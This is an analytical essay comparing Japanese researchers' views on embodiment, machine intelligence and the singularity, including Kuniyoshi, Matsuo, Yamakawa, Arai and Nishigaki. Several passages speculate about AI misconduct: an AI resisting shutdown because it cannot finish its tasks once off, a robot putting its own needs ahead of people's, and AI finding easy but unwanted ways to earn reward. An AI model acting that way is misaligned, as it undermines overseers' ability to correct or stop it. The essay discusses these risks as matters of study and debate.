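Kurzweil's other two claims, that machines will match people at every task and will improve themselves, are about performance. Some tasks, such as folding a shirt, require a body, but a machine could use one without having grown up in it. For everything else, Kuniyoshi's argument applies only if adapting to the unforeseen requires thinking as people do. By the end of 2026, AI without a body had provided strong evidence that it doesn't.

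The education ministry's *フィジカル・インテリジェンス研究（革新的なAIロボット研究）について* (2024) ("On Physical Intelligence Research") listed weaknesses that large general-purpose models had "in principle" compared with human intelligence. The list, which wasn't Kuniyoshi's, included coping with changing physical situations and constructing logical arguments. Two years later, AI had overcome the weakness in logic without acquiring a body. In November 2026, it was used to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that has deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof couldn't have been in the training data, because nobody had found one before.

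Mathematics suits a machine of this kind because its rules never change and the machine can check a proof one step at a time. The rules of logic limit every possible step in a proof, including steps nobody has tried, much as the length of a forearm limits every movement of the arm. Something other than a body may therefore be able to give a system the consistent constraint that Kuniyoshi wants.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time completed 2.5% of projects to that standard. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Clients' projects vary far more than chess positions do, so these results are better evidence of general adaptability than success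 at any one game.

These results are a problem for Kuniyoshi whether or not the AI behind them thinks as people do. If it does, human-like thought is possible without a body. If it does not, a good deal of adaptation is possible without human-like thought. He could still say that the systems adapt less well than people, but then a body would be one possible advantage among several, not a requirement. Researchers in his own field treat the question as open. The conference page OIST's *ECogS 2026* (2026), from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, includes the question of whether advances in language models "challenge, reinforce, or reorient embodied accounts of mind".

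His best reply starts with reliability. An agent that matches a professional on 41.3% of projects still falls short on most projects. In 2019 Kuniyoshi argued that a system should remain effective and safe even in unexpected circumstances, which an average score doesn't measure. In the 2024 slides he added that trained systems can fail at unpredictable moments and in ways no human would. This is a serious objection to letting such a system control a heavy robot in someone's home. Still, the index doesn't show that the failures are caused by the lack of a body, and the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

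He can also cite physical skill as evidence, though robots are improving quickly here as well. The winning time in Beijing's half-marathon for humanoid robots fell from 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds in 2025 to 50 minutes 26 seconds in April 2026, faster than the human world record, according to DATA WORLD's *フィジカルAI、日本は「脳」で勝てる* (2026) ("Physical AI: Japan Can Win with the 'Brain'"). Running along a road is a narrow test and gives little evidence of what a robot would do if a spectator collapsed in front of it.

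Skilled manual work is a better test of his view. DATA WORLD cited a survey of 4,342 Japanese manufacturers in which 52.6% said they needed to pass on workers' feel for adjusting a job to the circumstances. The survey's term for this includes *kotsu*, the word Kuniyoshi used for the knack of getting up. Tomoyuki Izu, who runs the robot developer Attraclab, told DATA WORLD that a robot can record an expert's movements but the reasons for them matter more. His company has experts explain their decisions aloud as they work, then trains robots on both the words and the movements. In July 2026 it announced a system that uses large language models as a robot's brain. If this approach succeeds, robots will have learned a craft without first growing up in a body.

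Kuniyoshi's laboratory has taught a robot to thread a needle by imitation, and its banana-peeling robot learned from 180,000 episodes of behaviour, according to his 2024 slides. This is evidence that physical skill can take a great deal of data to learn, but also that robots can learn it from data.

His reply is strongest on moral understanding, because a machine's success at mathematics or freelance work is little evidence that it has any. A language model may be better than most people at describing what would hurt someone and still have no concern for that person. Kuniyoshi proposes giving a machine that concern through a body and emotions of its own. He has not shown that this would work or that it would be safer than better training, and a robot with its own needs might put them ahead of ours.

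## How did his view compare with those of Matsuo and other Japanese commentators?

Yutaka Matsuo agreed with Kuniyoshi that a machine has to act in the world before it can understand language, but he expected deep learning to make this possible. He was a leading enthusiast of the third AI boom, and in 2015 he published a popular book, *人工知能は人間を超えるか* ("Will AI Surpass People?"). He also told audiences that year that he did not expect a singularity.

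### Matsuo on intelligence and life

On 3 June 2015 Matsuo, who, like Kuniyoshi, works at the University of Tokyo, spoke at the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, a government think tank. His slides have the same subtitle as the book, "What Lies Beyond Deep Learning". He argued that the brain works by electrical signals and chemical reactions, and that if this is information processing, a program should be able to do it too. He thought the AI pioneers of the 1950s had been right to believe this but had run into an obstacle that deep learning had now removed.

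The obstacle was that people had to tell the machine which features of the world mattered. If a program is meant to predict people's incomes from a table of their sex, home region, height and favourite colour, somebody has to notice that the table should also include age and occupation. Matsuo thought the frame problem and symbol grounding came from the same weakness. A computer that has only the words "horse with stripes" cannot use them to recognise a zebra at first sight, as a person who knows horses and stripes can. Matsuo expected deep learning to lead to solutions to both problems because it finds useful features in data by itself, whereas Kuniyoshi treated the problems as reasons to give a machine a body.

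Matsuo explained the singularity with a simple calculation, in which the outcome depends on whether each AI builds a successor more or less capable than itself. If each successor is 0.9 times as capable, almost nothing is left after 1,000 generations (0.9^1000 is about 10^−46), but if each is 1.1 times as capable, the last is about 10^41 times as capable as the first, which Matsuo treated as infinite. The calculation assumes a constant multiplier and leaves out how long each generation takes.

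He did not expect this to happen. He argued that a human being is intelligence plus life, and that life is extremely hard to make. Living things have goals of their own because organisms that did not preserve and reproduce themselves died out. AI has no such drives, so it looks for good ways to reach whatever goal people set. Matsuo, then an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, repeated the point in an interview that the research institute NIRA published in August 2015. He said people would use AI as a tool and it would never use them. Even if AI surpassed the human brain, he thought a singularity in which "AI creates AI" was unlikely.

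This is a better argument against machines deciding to conquer people than against machines improving themselves. A machine doesn't need a will to live to design a better machine, because people can give it that goal, as ELYZA aims to do in its research on recursive self-improvement. Nor does it need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, since it can't finish most tasks once it is off.

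Matsuo and Kuniyoshi both thought current AI lacked something that living things have, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions. In Matsuo's view, AI remains a tool because it has no natural drives. Kuniyoshi suspects that a moral sense grows out of bodily feeling and emotion, and wants to build machines that have both. If Matsuo is right about where goals come from, a robot with bodily needs might develop goals of its own, and people would lose the protection Matsuo expected from AI's lack of drives.

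### Matsuo's path from action to language

In his 2015 slides, Matsuo predicted the order in which deep learning would advance. A machine would first learn the features of images, then of sight, sound and touch together. Next it would add data about its own actions and learn what follows from them, which he expected to solve the frame problem. It would form concepts for verbs as well as nouns by acting on things. It would then attach words to its concepts, which would solve the symbol grounding problem, and finally learn from large amounts of text.

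In *Will AI surpass human intelligence?*, Matsuo (2016) gave the same order in English and acknowledged earlier researchers' work. He credited embodiment and cognitive developmental robotics, Kuniyoshi's field, with the idea that intelligence comes from interaction between an agent and its environment. In the 2015 slides he had also named Kuniyoshi and Minoru Asada of Osaka University as robot researchers tackling symbol grounding through embodiment. Matsuo later attended the university's AI council as an observer while Kuniyoshi chaired it. Matsuo therefore knew of Kuniyoshi's work, but none of this is evidence that the two ever debated the singularity.

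Both Kuniyoshi and Matsuo also used self-driving cars as an example. Kuniyoshi described one that couldn't respond to a sick passenger, and Matsuo asked what one would do after an earthquake, since it depended on precise maps. Matsuo called such systems "adult AI" because developers had built expert knowledge into them. "Child AI" would use deep learning to master things that children find easy, with little or no background knowledge.

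However, the two men wanted AI to have a body for different reasons. In Matsuo's plan, a robot's movements mainly supply more data for a general learning method. Kuniyoshi thinks the body also limits and organises what the robot can do, including in situations for which it has no data. If Matsuo is right, another source of data might replace the body.

Matsuo's 2016 timeline, which ended in 2030, put housework and nursing care before translation, and translation before secretarial work. Events have not followed that order. Large language models learned to translate and do office work from text, while robots that can help around the house are still a goal of programmes such as Kuniyoshi's. This also counts against Kuniyoshi's view that language has to grow out of movement and touch. He can answer that a model that learned language without them doesn't understand what it reads. Matsuo can use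 that answer less easily, because he was forecasting working products, and models learned to do the work from text.

### Did Matsuo change his mind?

In September 2016 Matsuo and eight co-authors, including Koichi Hori and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, published *人工知能と倫理* ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethics"). It set out the shared view of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's ethics committee, which Matsuo chaired. Matsuo and his co-authors wrote that nobody had found a workable way to build an AI that improves itself, but they thought it was hard to rule out the risk and noted that experts had misjudged technology before.

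They considered misuse by people more realistic and more urgent. In one of their examples, Dallas police had killed a gunman that July with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. Another was a conversational program that could persuade people to buy things, commit crimes or fall in love. They also took seriously an analysis by Google researchers of how AI could cause harm by accident, for instance when its designer gives it the wrong objective or it finds an easy but unwanted way to earn its reward. Such accidents could happen even if the AI had no drives of its own.

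The paper's conclusion is close to what Matsuo said in 2015, but the reason is different. If self-improvement requires life, it may stay out of reach for a very long time, but if researchers just don't know how to achieve it yet, the next discovery could remove the obstacle. Nine people signed the paper, so the change of reason may not have been Matsuo's.

Matsuo Lab's 2022 slides for the Cabinet Office also describe a limit that research could remove. According to the slides, deep learning was very strong at a single, uniform task with plenty of data and weak at tasks made up of other tasks, such as driving, but several more leaps were possible.

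In January 2025 Matsuo reviewed Kurzweil's newer book on the singularity for the newspaper *Nikkei*. Matsuo Lab's notice, *Book Review "Singularity is Closer" by Ray Kurzweil*, does not indicate his verdict, so it is unknown whether he still rejected the singularity by then.

### Kanade, Matsuda and Yamakawa

Takeo Kanade, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, had no doubt that machines would surpass people. In an August 2017 conversation with Naoko Tosa, an artist with a doctorate in engineering, for a Kyoto University magazine, he said this had seemed self-evident to him when he first heard the term "artificial intelligence" as a student in the late 1960s. Others told him that a computer might play chess but never shogi, because a machine couldn't grasp the Japanese idea of reusing captured pieces.

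Kanade reasoned that people are physical machines with electrical and chemical signals moving around inside them, so in time a computer should be able to do whatever they do. He said human intelligence was still far ahead and gave no date. His argument makes it plausible that some machine could equal a person, but it doesn't show that the machine could do without a body. Kuniyoshi could accept the whole argument, since bodies are physical too.

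Kanade also complained that people confuse three questions: whether machines can do something, whether we want them to, and whether they should. He answered the last with a formula for the ideal robot, which should provide what a person wants done, minus what the person can do, plus or minus a small amount. Slightly more help than needed feels kind, and slightly less makes people use their abilities and so keep them.

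Takuya Matsuda, who popularised the 2045 problem, accepted both Kurzweil's dates and his reason for them, the accelerating growth of computing. In *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* ("AI Systems Are Evolving Faster Than Exponentially"), Nakashima and Tsuda (2025) later objected that Kurzweil's argument about chips leaves out improvements in software, which would make progress faster than he assumed.

Matsuda's method was close to Kuniyoshi's. In his 2014 paper, Matsuda suggested that an AI should start out knowing nothing, like a baby, and learn by experiencing the world through a body. He thought the body could be a robot or a simulation in a virtual world. He expected such an AI by about 2029, which shows that someone can believe intelligence should develop through a body and still accept Kurzweil's timetable.

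Matsuda also worried about who would raise the AI. Values differ between countries and families, and in his view children form them in conversation with their parents. He thought an AI raised by Westerners would have Christian values and one raised by Chinese people would see China as the centre of the world, so Japan might need its own AI. This assumes each nation has a single set of values. But if a machine learns values from the people around it, as Matsuda believed, then having a body does not determine which values it learns. This is a problem for Kuniyoshi's hope of basing morality on bodily experience.

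Hiroshi Yamakawa gave both a date and a mechanism. He organised a study group on brain-like AI with Matsuo of the University of Tokyo and Yuji Ichisugi. The group hypothesised that the brain is a set of learning machines, each with its own function, so engineers could build similar machines and connect them in a similar way. Attendance at its meetings grew from 100 people in December 2013 to 450 in May 2015.

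In a 2017 Future of Life Institute interview, *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence*, Yamakawa gave 2030 as the average estimate for human-level AI among people in his organisation. Such an AI could do the work of an AI researcher, and running great numbers of them day and night would drastically speed up research. This mechanism avoids Matsuo's objection, because the AIs would need a task and computers to run on, but no will to live.

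Yamakawa wanted to copy the brain partly for safety, because he thought people would find it easier to communicate with a superintelligence that thought as they do. Kuniyoshi makes a similar argument about robots with bodies partly like ours. In both cases, similarity would make a machine easier to understand but would not guarantee that it was friendly, since people understand one another fairly well and still fight wars.

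Yamakawa worried most about extinction. He compared humanity in the past to people armed with bamboo spears in a large field, who could hardly wipe themselves out. Technology moves them into a small room full of bombs, where one person can kill everybody. Defences usually come later than new weapons, and AI speeds up the development of both, so he thought it was not too early to work on safety.

In 2017 he still expected people to control the basic direction of a society that included superintelligent machines, even though nobody could fully understand it. His 2025 statement calls for humans and AIs to "live in symbiosis and flourish together". A columnist on NDTV took this to mean an equal partnership, and reported that the statement had dozens of signatories. Yamakawa argued that people in Asia would find it easier to see machines as peers. The columnist cited a survey in which 25% of Japanese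 respondents said products using AI made them nervous, compared with 64% of Americans. The survey was about products people use now, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a machine more intelligent than themselves, and it doesn't address whether such a machine would want the partnership.

### Arai and Nishigaki

Noriko Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics, led a project to find out whether a robot could get into the University of Tokyo. In the same set of NIRA interviews as Matsuo, she reported that the robot's mock-exam results were about average. With a good choice of subjects, it had an 80% chance of admission to 80% of Japan's private universities. But she compared deep learning to principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising data, and said it couldn't understand meaning. She also couldn't believe that it would come to make rational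 judgements beyond human ability.

AI has since passed that limit, at least in mathematics, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. Arai's claim about meaning holds only if understanding is more than performance, and so does Kuniyoshi's complaint about GPT. But Kuniyoshi thinks a body could supply the missing meaning, whereas Arai was more concerned with what happens when a machine that understands nothing does an office worker's job well enough. She thought big companies would have to choose between protecting jobs and staying competitive, and that families might stop paying for university.

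In a 2016 essay for Hitachi, Arai added that people would lose the ability to feel emotions before AI gained it. She gave the example of rice cakes, which are better grilled than microwaved. People know the difference at first, but they take the easier option so often that they stop noticing it. Like Kuniyoshi Sakai, who warned that people might give up, she described machines catching up because people decline.

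The information scientist Toru Nishigaki rejected Kurzweil's hypothesis on philosophical grounds in his 2018 book *AI原論* ("The Principles of AI"). According to Yamamoto's *Book Review Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, Nishigaki argued that a machine's operating rules come from outside, while a living thing changes its own rules to suit its surroundings. The way it changes them can also change, which no outside observer can predict. By this definition of autonomy, no programmed system is autonomous, however clever it is.

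Nishigaki also doubted that deep learning acquires human concepts. Japanese supermarkets sell the same fish as *hamachi* if it is farmed and *buri* if it is wild, a distinction that depends on more than appearance. He thought Kurzweil's plan contradicted itself, because copying an imperfect human brain could not produce perfect knowledge. But the singularity doesn't require perfect knowledge, since a copied brain running a thousand times faster could surpass people and still make mistakes.

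Kuniyoshi and Nishigaki both start from the way a living thing interacts with its surroundings, but Kuniyoshi thinks engineers can reproduce that interaction. His 12-legged robot found a new way of walking after it hit a wall, with no program to coordinate its legs. Nishigaki could reply that people had still chosen the equation that drove each leg. They disagree over whether something people designed can become autonomous. A more capable robot would not settle this, because Nishigaki's definition of autonomy depends on where the rules came from.

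He feared that AI would blur responsibility. If a decision mixes human and machine judgement, the people who run the system can blame the machine, and the public may treat it as an oracle. He wanted researchers to build tools that amplify human intelligence.

### Where Kuniyoshi stood among them

The table compares the seven commentators on whether machines can equal people, what current AI lacks, what the main danger is and what research should do. The entries for Matsuo describe his views in 2015 and 2016.

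| | Can machines equal people? | What is missing? | Main danger | What should research do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuniyoshi | Yes, with a body (inferred); whether they will surpass people is unknown | A body and childlike development | Failure in unforeseen situations (inferred) | Build robots that develop through bodily experience |
| Matsuo | Yes in principle, but a singularity is unlikely | Life, and so goals of its own | Misuse by people | Apply deep learning to physical work |
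| Matsuda | Yes, by about 2029 | Taste, emotions and values | Lost jobs and loss of control | Raise a Japanese AI in a real or virtual body |
| Kanade | Yes, eventually | Enough computing ability | Help that weakens people (inferred) | Build robots that support and extend people's abilities |
| Yamakawa | Yes, around 2030 | Some of the brain's functions | Extinction | Model AI on the brain and work on safety |
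| Arai | No | Understanding of meaning | Lost office jobs | Establish what AI can and cannot do |
| Nishigaki | No | The autonomy of living things | Blurred responsibility | Amplify human intelligence |

Kuniyoshi was closer to Matsuo and Kanade than to Arai and Nishigaki on whether machines can equal people, because he set out to build one that does. His objections to current AI resemble Arai's, but he objects to a method. He differed most from Yamakawa on danger. Kuniyoshi has written about robots that fail unpredictably or harm people nearby, which is a problem even if robots never become more intelligent than humans. It is not known whether he also fears a superintelligence.

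Most of the seven recommended research they were already doing. Yamakawa ran a laboratory for brain-like AI, Matsuo taught deep learning, and Kuniyoshi had spent decades on robots and infant development. They may have chosen their fields because they held these views, but their support for their own research programmes is weak evidence that the programmes are right.

Matsuo and Kuniyoshi both wanted AI that could do physical work, because Japan's population was ageing and it was short of workers in farming and construction. In 2015 Matsuo thought Japan could catch up with the leaders in about two years if it trained a new generation of engineers in deep learning. Kuniyoshi argued in 2026 that Japan should not try to catch up by copying them.
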